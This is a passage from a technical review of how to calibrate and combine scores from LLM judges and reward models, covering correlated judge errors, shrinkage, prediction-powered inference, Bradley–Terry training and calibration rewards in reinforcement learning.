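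Real graders also differ in reliability and in how they use the scale. *Who can we trust?* (2026) points out that averaging judges' probabilities treats all judges as equally reliable and gives them one shared calibration. *AGORA* (2026) describes a method that fits a single model to all the ratings at once. The model gives each answer a hidden quality. It gives each judge a "discrimination", which measures how sharply the judge's ratings change with quality, and a set of thresholds, which capture leniency or a narrow range. The method turns the hidden quality into a score only after combining all the ratings, so it also pools before shrinking.

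### Errors that graders share

All nine graders may overrate the same answer, for instance because it cites a convincing source that doesn't exist. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, give a formula for what averaging leaves behind. If each grader's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of k graders has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

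Adding graders reduces the second term toward zero, but σ²ρ always remains.

If ρ is 0.5, averaging nine graders reduces the noise variance from 1 to only 0.56. The right shrinkage factor is then 0.64, so an average raw score of 8 should become 6.9. A program that assumed independent errors would report 7.7. The table shows the mean squared error over the whole pool.

| Method, with nine graders | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
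|---|---|---|
| Average the raw scores | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Shrink each score, then average | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Average, then shrink once by the right factor | 0.10 | 0.36 |

Averaging unbiased scores is therefore better than averaging separately shrunken ones only if the graders' errors are fairly independent. In this example, the advantage disappears once the correlation between errors exceeds 0.25.

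A common summary for k graders whose errors have mean correlation ρ is the effective number of graders, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), the number of independent graders whose average would be equally noisy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. On the main dataset the mean error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. An unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6.

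When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although identifying the best judge requires labels. More sophisticated voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Some of the shared error may come from judges interpreting the labels in the same way rather than from faulty reasoning. On the items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the wrong verdicts were "contradiction", a label the annotators used for only a sixth of all items.

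Newer and more accurate judges also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The errors of ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

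Adding five of these small-model judges to a panel of six frontier judges raised its effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, while a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. The effective number measures how independent the judges' errors are, not how often they occur, so it is a poor target on its own. On a second dataset, which covered safety, the frontier judges were less accurate and the mixed panel did best.

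Shared errors also make comparisons between models look too certain. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs and tested each sample for a difference twice, first counting every judge's vote as a separate observation and then counting each pair once. On one category of the benchmark, the first test found a significant difference and the second did not in 28% of samples. On mathematics, this happened in at most 2%.

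Some published correlations probably overstate how much judges have in common. Liu and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.78 among six small judges, which would make the six worth 1.2 independent judges. They measured error as the distance between a judge's score and a human rating, so any mistake in the human rating counts as an error by all six judges. Shrinkage also inflates the correlation. In the running example, graders with independent noise have errors that correlate at 0.5 once each has shrunk its own score, because they all underrate good answers and overrate bad ones. Stretching the average removes that part of the shared error, but it can't remove error from a shared misconception.

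### Averaging probabilities

Suppose that half the programs in a batch are correct, and that three graders each run a different test on one program and estimate a 70% chance that it is correct. Each grader's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so if the three tests provide independent evidence, the combined odds are (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. Averaging the three estimates gives 70%, which would be right if all three graders had run the same test.

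The average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident unless the forecasters always agree. To see why, let V be the average variance of the individual forecasts. If a forecast is calibrated, its covariance with the outcome equals its own variance, so the averaged forecast has a covariance of V with the outcome. Its variance is only V − D, where D is the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and their mean. The line that predicts the outcome from the averaged forecast therefore has a slope of

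V / (V − D)

The correction factor is above 1 whenever the forecasters disagree, so the average is too close to the base rate. The formula also works for scores. For the nine shrunken scores, V is 0.5 and D is 0.22, which again gives a correction factor of 1.8.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) also ties the degree of underconfidence to disagreement, and credits Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) with the result for yes-or-no events. However, averaging overconfident forecasts can improve calibration, a result that the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) attributes to Hora (2004).

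The usual remedy for an underconfident average is extremising, which means moving it further from the base rate. With a base rate of 50%, one can multiply the average log odds by a constant:

final log odds = a × average log odds

If the graders all have the same evidence, a should be 1. If their evidence is independent, a should be the number of graders, which gives the 93% above. If their evidence is partly correlated, bell-shaped and equally strong for each grader, a should be the effective number of graders. Suppose nine graders each report 70%. Independent evidence would justify 99.95%, but evidence with a correlation of 0.39 would justify only about 86%.

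In practice, forecasters fit the correction to past cases. Satopää and colleagues proposed a simple model based on log odds in 2014. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites that model in its work on combining language models' forecasts. Ranjan and Gneiting's own correction passes the average through a curve with two adjustable parameters. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends this correction from yes-or-no events to quantities.

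Tests on language models show that assuming independence can make combined verdicts far too confident. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combined the verdicts of 38 judges on 350 pairs of answers. Adding up the log odds as if the judges were independent picked the better answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% for a simple majority. But the log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 1.22, compared with 0.57 when the share of votes served as the probability. Reporting 50% for every pair would have scored 0.69. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) combined several models' answers in a similar way. The combined answers had an average confidence of 99.1% but were right 76.9% of the time.

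Evidence that panels of LLM judges need extremising is much weaker. Liu and colleagues tried three settings for pooling judges' score distributions, and the one that made the result more extreme did best. Its average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.3832, compared with 0.3828 without extremising. They interpret this as a sign that the panel was underconfident, but the difference is tiny and rank correlation is a poor test of calibration.

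### The average score of a new model

Developers also average scores over many answers to estimate how good a model is. A calibrated grader gets this average right for the pool it was fitted to, but it understates how far a new model differs from that pool. Suppose the new model's answers have an average quality of 7, the old pool's average is 5, and calibration halves each score's distance from the old average. The raw scores average 7, but the calibrated scores average 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so they show only half of the improvement. Scoring more answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

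Here too, the solution is to average the raw scores before shrinking. The average of 400 raw scores has a sampling variance of only 0.005, so it needs hardly any shrinkage.

Pass rates behave the same way. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. In the old pool, 60% of answers are correct, so the judge passes 62%. The new model gets 80% right, and the judge passes 76% of its answers. A program could replace each verdict with the calibrated probability for the old pool that the answer is correct, which is 87% after a pass and 16% after a fail. These probabilities average the correct 60% for the old pool, but only 70% for the new model, below its true 80%.

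The Rogan–Gladen estimator solves this by applying the earlier correction for noisy verifiers to the judge's pass rate instead of to single verdicts. It dates from 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With a false-positive rate f of 0.2 and a miss rate m of 0.1, the estimator gives (0.76 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2 − 0.1) = 0.8 for the new model, which is right. If the judge is weak, the formula magnifies any error in its inputs. For a judge that is right 60% of the time on both correct and wrong answers, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of one point in the judge's pass rate becomes an error of five points in the estimate. The formula can also give impossible results, such as an estimate of −7% if the first judge passed only 15% of a small sample by chance.

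### Correcting the average with human labels

To estimate f and m, developers need some answers that people have labelled. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same labels more directly:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers − average of (judge's verdict − human label)

Suppose that the judge passes 76% of 10,000 answers from the new model. People label another 200, of which the judge passes 152 and people pass 160. The judge's pass rate on those 200 is 4 points too low, so PPI adds 4 points to the 76% and estimates 80%. PPI is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of the new model's answers. A refinement, PPI++, weights the judge's verdicts according to how well they track the human labels. If the judge is useless, the weight is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

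*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods. Its formulas give the following standard errors for the example.

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 2.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.3 |
| PPI | 2.5 |
| PPI++ | 2.2 |

Here the Rogan–Gladen estimate is worse than ignoring the judge. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples it has a higher variance than PPI whenever the judge makes any errors. They also prove that for yes-or-no labels, no method beats PPI++ with the best weight in large samples. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen's confidence intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

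They also derive an efficient estimator that works for any kind of score. It replaces each score with the calibrated estimate, averages these estimates, and adds the average difference between the human labels and the calibrated estimates in the labelled sample. So calibrated scores are the best ones to average after all, provided that the mean is then corrected using human labels of the new model's outputs.

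Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and gave the methods 10% of the human votes, or 40 to 50 for each pair of models. In three of the six tests, the nominal 90% intervals for the judges' uncorrected win rates never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. But the standard formula gives a width of about 0.25 for that many human votes alone, so these judges do not seem to have saved any labelling.

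The comparison assumes that people have labelled some of the new model's answers. If the only labels come from the old pool, Rogan–Gladen can be the better method. In that pool, the judge passed 62% of answers and 60% were correct, so its average error was +2 points. PPI would subtract those two points from the new model's 76% pass rate and give 74%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 80% if the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

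### How much labelling a judge can save

A judge's error rates often differ between the models it grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that a fairly accurate judge can rank models in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own answers, of which 80% are correct. Model A gets those questions and another 5% right, and model B gets those and another 10% right. Model A agrees with the judge on 95% of questions, the 80% that both get right and the 15% that both get wrong. Model B agrees on 90%, so the judge ranks the better model second. In a test on real models, Llama 3 70B answered 79% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, but using its answers as the key scrambled the ranking of the top ten models.

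Human labels can correct this, but they limit how much work the judge can save. Let r be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass-or-fail verdicts, no unbiased method can make n human labels worth more than

n / (1 − r²)

In the example, r² is 0.43, so the 200 labels combined with the judge's scores are at most as useful as about 350 labels without the judge. If the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model, r² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels, however many answers it scores.

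For example, suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly, and a judge fails all of its wrong answers and 5% of its correct ones. The judge is right about 95% of the time, but only about half of the answers it fails are wrong, and using it multiplies the effective number of labels by at most 1.9. For any agreement rate below 100%, Dorner and colleagues construct a judge that agrees with the truth at that rate and has no average error, yet doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

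In experiments on MMLU and a chatbot benchmark, the best possible factor for pass-or-fail verdicts stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor, but not above two for models at least as good as the judge. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to any judge that meets its conditions. The limit does not apply where judging is much easier than answering, and it matters less to developers who evaluate weaker models because those models are cheap to run.

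The theorem also covers only methods that are unbiased for every pattern of judge errors. A developer who assumes that a judge treats similar models alike can reuse labels from earlier models and save more labeling, but the estimate will be biased if the assumption is wrong.

### One regression for graders and models

A regression can test assumptions of this kind. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out a framework from the UK AI Security Institute that evaluates graders and models together. It treats each score from 1 to 10 as a reading of a continuous hidden score, with estimated cutpoints that divide it into ten levels. To compare models, an analyst can write the hidden score as

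baseline + grader effect + model effect + (grader × model) effect

The grader effect shows whether an AI grader is stricter or more lenient overall than a person. If the grader is equally strict with every model, the differences between models on the hidden scale don't change. The last term measures whether a grader favours a particular model, such as its own. This is the regression's version of a judge bias that varies between models, and it distorts comparisons.

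The framework is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect, and the range is wide when there are few human scores. Analysts can add terms for the length of an answer or for individual questions. With many graders, they can let each grader's effect vary around one average for people and another for AI graders. They can also decide in advance how large a difference must be to matter, and check whether the whole range falls below that size.

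Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data, so their paper explains how to measure graders' biases but does not estimate them for real graders. In the simplest version, a grader effect only moves scores up or down, so it can't represent a grader that compresses the scale. That requires a separate slope for each grader, like the discrimination in *AGORA*.

### Estimates that serve three purposes

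Someone with scores for many answers or models may want an accurate estimate of each one, the right ranking, and the right overall distribution, for example to know how many exceed a threshold. *Triple-goal estimates in two-stage hierarchical models* (Shen and Louis, 1998) explains that no single set of estimates is best for all three. Posterior means, such as the calibrated scores in the running example, have the smallest squared error but are less spread out than the true values.

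Shen and Louis looked for a compromise, which works in three steps:

1. For each answer, calculate the probability distribution of its true quality given its scores. The average of these distributions estimates the distribution of quality over all the answers.
2. Estimate each answer's expected rank by adding up the probabilities that it is at least as good as each of the others. Sort the answers by this number.
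3. Give the lowest-ranked answer the lowest value in the estimated distribution, the next answer the next value, and so on.

In the running example with a single grader, this is almost the same as keeping 71% of each raw score's distance from 5, the compromise described earlier that gives the scores the same spread as the true values.

| | Calibrated scores | Triple-goal estimates | Raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
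| Mean squared error | 0.5 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Share at 8 or above (true share: 1 in 740) | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 59 |

The squared error rises by about a sixth, but the distribution is right. An older method, constrained Bayes, stretches the posterior means until they have the right spread, but Shen and Louis found that their own approach served the three goals better.

All three columns put the answers in the same order because the noise is equal. When it isn't, even ranking by posterior mean can work poorly. Suppose a leaderboard has ten models known to be worth 6.5, model A known to be worth 6.0, and a new model B with a posterior mean of 5.9 and a standard deviation of 1. A has a higher posterior mean than B but is certainly worse than the ten, while B has a 27% chance of beating each of them. Counting from the bottom, A's expected rank is 1.5 and B's is 4.2, so B should be placed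 above A if the aim is to make the ranks as accurate as possible. A is still the better choice if the aim is to pick the one with the higher expected quality.

Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, show that the best ranking depends on its purpose. For example, the best way to identify the top tenth of candidates is to rank them by their probability of being in it. They also warn that even the best ranking can be poor when the data are noisy, and recommend always reporting how reliable a ranking is.

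Triple-goal estimates depend more on the assumed distribution of true quality than posterior means do, because they copy its shape. *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models* (Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues, 2006) found that the choice of distribution made little difference when the data were informative, but could change the conclusions a great deal when the data were noisier. Estimating the distribution without assuming a particular shape, such as a bell curve, protected against this problem and was almost as accurate as assuming a bell curve when the bell curve was correct.

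## What reward model training produces

Developers choose a reward model's labels and training objective, usually without explicitly deciding whether its scores should be calibrated or unbiased. Those choices determine the scores the model would give with unlimited data and perfect training. Real reward models' scores differ from these, often in a predictable direction.

### Ratings and pass-or-fail labels

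The simplest objective is squared error on human ratings. Suppose the model has evidence x about an answer and reports s, while a person gives the answer a rating r. The average loss for that evidence is

E[(s − r)² | x] = Var(r | x) + (s − E[r | x])²

The model can reduce only the second term, which is zero when s is the average rating of answers with that evidence. That average is the ideal score, so the ideal score is calibrated for ratings. It is also calibrated for true quality if the raters' errors average zero given the evidence. In the running example, the ideal score is compressed because it keeps only half of each raw score's distance from 5.

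This compression happens because the model can't fully tell how good an answer is. Random errors in the ratings don't cause it, because they average out over a large training set. More careful raters reduce the number of labels a developer needs, but the ideal scores spread out only if the model gets better at telling good answers from bad ones.

For pass-or-fail labels, the usual objective is cross-entropy. If the model states a probability q, its loss is −log q when the answer passes and −log(1 − q) when it fails. If a share p of answers with the same evidence pass, the average loss is

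−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

If an answer passes with probability p and the model gives it a score of q, the slope of the expected cross-entropy loss with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). This is zero only at q = p, so the ideal score is the probability of passing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes outcome reward models, which use this loss at every token of an answer, with the final result as the label. At each token, they estimate the chance that the answer will turn out correct.

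Process reward models score each step of a solution, and developers often read these scores as the chance of eventual success. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that leading process reward models often overestimate this chance. The correct estimate also depends on which model finishes the solution, so one that is accurate for a strong model is too high for a weak one.

The ideal probability that an answer is correct depends on the base rate of correct answers in the training set. If half the training answers were correct but only 20% of the policy's answers are, a score of 0.8 should be lowered to 0.5. This may be why changing the mix of successes and failures raised SWE-RM's calibration error so much but hardly affected its ranking.

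### Pairs of answers

Most preference data consist of pairs, with a label for the answer that someone preferred. The standard objective comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. This is cross-entropy again, applied to the gap between two scores. If 80% of annotators prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the gap is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. An ideal model is therefore calibrated for the probability that people prefer one answer to another, but its score for either answer isn't necessarily a calibrated estimate of that answer's quality.

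The scores have no fixed zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that adding a constant to both answers' scores leaves the preference probability unchanged, and that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model could therefore give a bad poem a 6 and an excellent program a 2 with no increase in its loss. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that if training pairs never cross domains, the data give no basis for comparing scores between them. Training still produces some constant for each prompt, but it comes from shared parameters and penalties on large scores rather than from the preferences.

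The unit of the reward score isn't fixed either. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one by setting the scale of the noise in people's comparisons to 1. If the scale is really τ, a quality difference of Δ appears as a score gap of Δ/τ. Suppose A is two points better than B. If τ is 1, 88% of annotators prefer A and the gap is 2. On a topic where τ is 4, only 62% prefer A and the gap is 0.5, so the same improvement in quality earns a quarter of the reward. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that choices determine only this ratio, so separating quality from noise takes an extra assumption, such as a fixed total for the reward weights.

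When annotators skim, their preferences may not be enough to determine how good each response is. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) allows attention to vary between pairs and lets annotators fall back on a default choice. It proves that, with suitable defaults, any set of quality values can produce the observed preferences, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help.

Even if τ is 1 everywhere, the gap is not the best estimate of the difference in quality when the model is uncertain, because Bradley–Terry training can shrink a large but uncertain difference more than a posterior mean would. Suppose that A is equally likely to be four points better than B or exactly as good. Annotators would prefer A 98% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, or 74% overall, so the ideal gap is 1.05, while the expected difference in quality is 2.

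A raw Bradley–Terry score is neither calibrated nor unbiased, because it isn't on the scale of the quality it should measure. A developer can supply a scale by collecting ratings for some of the answers and fitting a curve that predicts the rating from the score. If the score's zero point differs between kinds of prompt, each kind needs its own curve. The developer can instead pick a reference answer for each prompt and report the probability that people would prefer the new answer to it.

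### Why trained models miss the ideal

Preference datasets often contain only one choice per pair. If a model can score the chosen answer higher in every training pair, no finite set of scores is best, because widening the gaps between chosen and rejected answers always reduces the loss. A gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.127, a gap of 5 gives 0.007, and a gap of 10 gives almost none. Training therefore pushes the model toward certainty, even on pairs where a larger group of annotators would split 60 to 40.

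Penalties on large weights and early stopping shrink the gaps between scores. Lambert reports that developers most often train reward models for one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. Even one pass can cause overfitting if the pairs share answers. For InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers make 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. Treating the pairs as separate examples made the reward model overfit, so the developers averaged the loss over all the pairs from a prompt. After such measures, the gaps between scores can still be too large or can become too small, and only a test on new pairs will show which.

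Some developers have widened the gaps deliberately. Llama 2's developers trained its reward model with a margin, a number subtracted from the gap before calculating the loss. If annotators rated the chosen answer 5 and the rejected one 2, the margin could be 3. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A and the margin is 3 whichever answer wins. The gap that minimizes the loss is then about 4.1 instead of 1.39, and anyone who applied the usual formula to it would conclude that 98% of annotators prefer A. Lambert notes that Llama 3's developers dropped the margin because its benefits diminished as they scaled up.

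Developers usually correct scores that are too far apart or too close together by dividing the log odds by a constant, called the temperature, which they fit to held-out labels after training. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) warns that this step can fail in the same way as training. If the model gets every held-out example right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes the model certain of everything. The paper therefore sets a limit on the temperature.

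*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested a correction of this kind during reinforcement learning. Both authors work for FuturixAI, which built the grader. They fitted a multiplier and a shift for the log odds to 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then kept both fixed while training Qwen3-1.7B on maths. On Qwen's answers, the grader's expected calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the grader's underlying model and the same correction but took its probabilities from the next token.

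In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The grader's average score was 0.28, but just 17% of the answers were correct, so a correction fitted to one pool of problems did not carry over to a harder one. They also read reports on several leading models trained with model judges, including DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, and found no information in them on whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

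### Raters with different tastes and scales

Pooling annotators' preferences can hide disagreement. Suppose half of them prefer a short answer to a long one 90% of the time, and the other half prefer the long one just as strongly. The pooled preference is 50%, so the ideal reward gap is zero, the same as for two answers that nobody can tell apart.

People also use rating scales differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this with per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. The method leaves the reward model alone and fits a line for each rater j:

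rating = slope_j × reward + offset_j

When a rater has only a few ratings, the line fitted to them is unreliable, so the method shrinks each rater's slope and offset toward the average for all raters, using the same formula as in the running example.

Raj tested it on PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored AI answers from 0 to 100. The test covered 1,394 people and measured how well each method predicted a person's scores on answers that weren't used to fit the method.

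| Method | Root mean squared error | Change from a single line |
|---|---|---|
| One line for all raters | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines, shrunk toward the average | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the 8.58% comes from fitting a separate line for each rater, and shrinkage adds about 1.5 points. Adjusting only the offsets gives 7.46%, while adjusting only the slopes gives 0.74%. So the method mainly estimates how generous or strict each rater is, which it could do even with a useless reward model. Accuracy in choosing between two answers stayed at 68.3%, because a line with a positive slope preserves their order.

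The correction made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Like any shrinkage, it is inaccurate for people who really are unusual, and Raj recommends checking how it affects minority raters when their views matter. It also needs at least five ratings per person to predict better than the single line. In a different test, on coherence ratings, it made predictions far worse for reward models built on Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B.

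Raj argues that the correction also matters for reinforcement learning, and reports that a policy trained on the uncorrected reward collapsed while one trained on the corrected reward did not. But an offset in the reward doesn't change the average update, and changing its slope acts like changing the KL penalty. A run with the original reward and a different penalty would show whether the correction for individual raters had helped.

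### Rewards for correct verdicts

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train graders that write out their reasoning before they judge. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained judges on 22,000 pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. A judge got a reward of 1 for naming the better answer and 0 otherwise. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) used the same kind of reward for verdicts on single answers.

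This reward gives a judge no reason to report doubt. *SanSi* (2026) says such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability". If an answer is correct with probability 0.7, the verdict "correct" earns 0.7 on average and "incorrect" earns 0.3. The best policy always gives the more likely verdict, whether its probability is 51% or 99%. Asking a judge that follows this policy many times and counting its verdicts would not recover the doubt. A judge that says "correct" a share v of the time earns 0.3 + 0.4v on average, which is highest when v is 1, so the best policy gives the same verdict every time.

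Whitehouse and colleagues also trained judges that give scores, with a reward of 1 if the better answer got the higher score. This reward doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the scores, so 6 and 5 earn as much as 10 and 0. Bradley–Terry training, by contrast, ties the gap to how often people disagree. The judge that scored both answers together produced scores that clustered on a few values, with large gaps between the better and the worse answer. A judge trained to score each answer separately produced smaller gaps.

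A small change to the reward fixes the problem for a grader that outputs a probability for each verdict. The program samples a verdict according to those probabilities. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the grader gave that verdict. Suppose the grader gives "correct" a probability of 0.9 when the true figure is 0.7. The average reward is then 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 for "correct" and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for "incorrect". Training moves probability from "correct" to "incorrect" until both averages are zero, at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

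*Narrow Decision Models* gives a short proof. Let q_a be the stated probability of verdict a, and let c_a be 1 if that verdict is right and 0 if not. The average update is

Σ q_a (c_a − q_a) ∇log q_a = Σ (c_a − q_a) ∇q_a = −½ ∇ Σ (q_a − c_a)²

The last sum is the Brier score, a squared error for probabilities. Like cross-entropy, it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best expected result. In *SanSi*'s experiments, a model trained with this reward had a lower calibration error than one trained directly on the labels in all three runs (0.076 versus 0.093 on average), with nearly the same accuracy. Both methods have the same optimum, so when the labels are known, *Narrow Decision Models* prefers direct training, which avoids sampling noise.

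### Graders that write a number

A grader that reasons in text usually writes its probability as text too, and training can penalize it by the Brier score of that number. If the true probability is p and the grader writes q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q = p.

*Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) used cross-entropy instead. Its grader rates solutions from 0 to 10. Before calculating the reward, the method converts a rating v to the probability 0.1 + 0.08v, which runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so that no penalty is infinite. The best rating for a solution with probability p of being correct is therefore (p − 0.1)/0.08, within the limits of the scale.

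| Best report when the chance of a correct answer is | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the right verdict | "correct" | "correct" | "correct" |
| Brier score or cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Garg and colleagues' reward (rating out of 10) | 5.1 | 7.5 | 10 |

A user who reads a rating of 7.5 as a 75% chance will be overconfident. Converting the rating back with the same formula fixes this, but it can't distinguish between solutions with at least a 90% chance, because they all get a 10.

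The judge described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) scores two answers for helpfulness and picks the better one. It earns 4 points for ranking them correctly, minus a penalty based on the Huber loss of its scores, which grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones. In 78% of groups, every sample picked the same answer, so all the samples got the same ranking reward and the judge could learn only from the penalty.

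The developers call this penalty "calibration", but its optimum lies between the mean and the median. If seven of ten raters would give an answer 5 and the other three would give it 1, the mean is 3.8. With the threshold this judge uses for helpfulness scores, the score with the lowest Huber loss is about 4.6.

GRPO can spoil a proper scoring rule for graders. Each group contains several judgments of one answer, so all the judgments in a group share a label. Suppose that 70% of answers of some kind are correct, and the grader's stated probabilities are all close to 0.7. Correct answers pull the probabilities up, and wrong ones pull them down. Under the Brier score, each pull is proportional to the distance from the label, which is about 0.3 for correct answers and 0.7 for wrong ones. The average pulls are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 upward and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 downward, so they cancel.

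Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes every pull equally strong. The upward pulls then outnumber the downward ones 70 to 30, so the grader drifts toward certainty. Cross-entropy has the same problem. Garg and colleagues, who trained with GRPO, say that squared error often pushes predictions to the extremes, as this would. The Indic judge's developers subtract the group's average but don't divide, to avoid magnifying small differences in the penalty.

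### Evidence from models that answer questions

Most research on confidence under reinforcement learning concerns models that answer questions and say how sure they are. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO and rewarded only correct answers. On the AIME 2024 competition, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error, counting only the bins where confidence was higher than accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 even though training improved its accuracy.

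One remedy is to add the Brier score to the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. With the best confidence, q = p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². It rises with p, so the model does best by giving its likeliest answer and stating the true probability. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone. Accuracy was 62.1% and 63.0% respectively.

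Cross-entropy can't replace the Brier score here. An answer with an even chance of being right earns at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, whatever confidence the model states, while an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model states zero confidence. The model would therefore gain by giving nonsense with zero confidence. A grader can't do this, because it doesn't choose the answer it judges. Even if it states a verdict and its confidence in that verdict, the penalty at the best confidence is the same for both verdicts, so the likelier one still earns more.

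Ma and colleagues found that adding the Brier score noticeably reduced accuracy on AIME 2024. They prove that when a model is overconfident and its confidence is higher on correct answers, the update that most improves accuracy conflicts with the one that improves calibration. Their method applies a correctness reward only to the reasoning and a calibration reward only to the words that state the confidence. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, it cut Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of plain GRPO. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that a cross-entropy reward for confidence could do marked harm under plain GRPO, and it also assigns credit to each segment separately.

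*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for weak calibration signals. When a model is nearly always confident, correct answers get high calibration rewards and wrong ones get low rewards. The model can therefore raise its calibration reward by answering better, and learns little about which confidence to state. This explanation doesn't apply to graders. All the judgments in a grader's group concern the same answer, so their calibration rewards differ only if their stated numbers do.

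### Numbers that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that the model samples. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked at three models before this training and found that each stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses. Most of the models' wrong answers also came with high confidence.

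Wang and colleagues prove that the update for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model samples it. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time but states 0.9 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 0.3 in the remaining one. The average Brier penalty is 0.57 for stating 0.9 and 0.21 for stating 0.3, so switching to 0.3 would greatly reduce the penalty. Yet the average update toward 0.3 is only 1/250 of what it would be if the model stated each value half the time.

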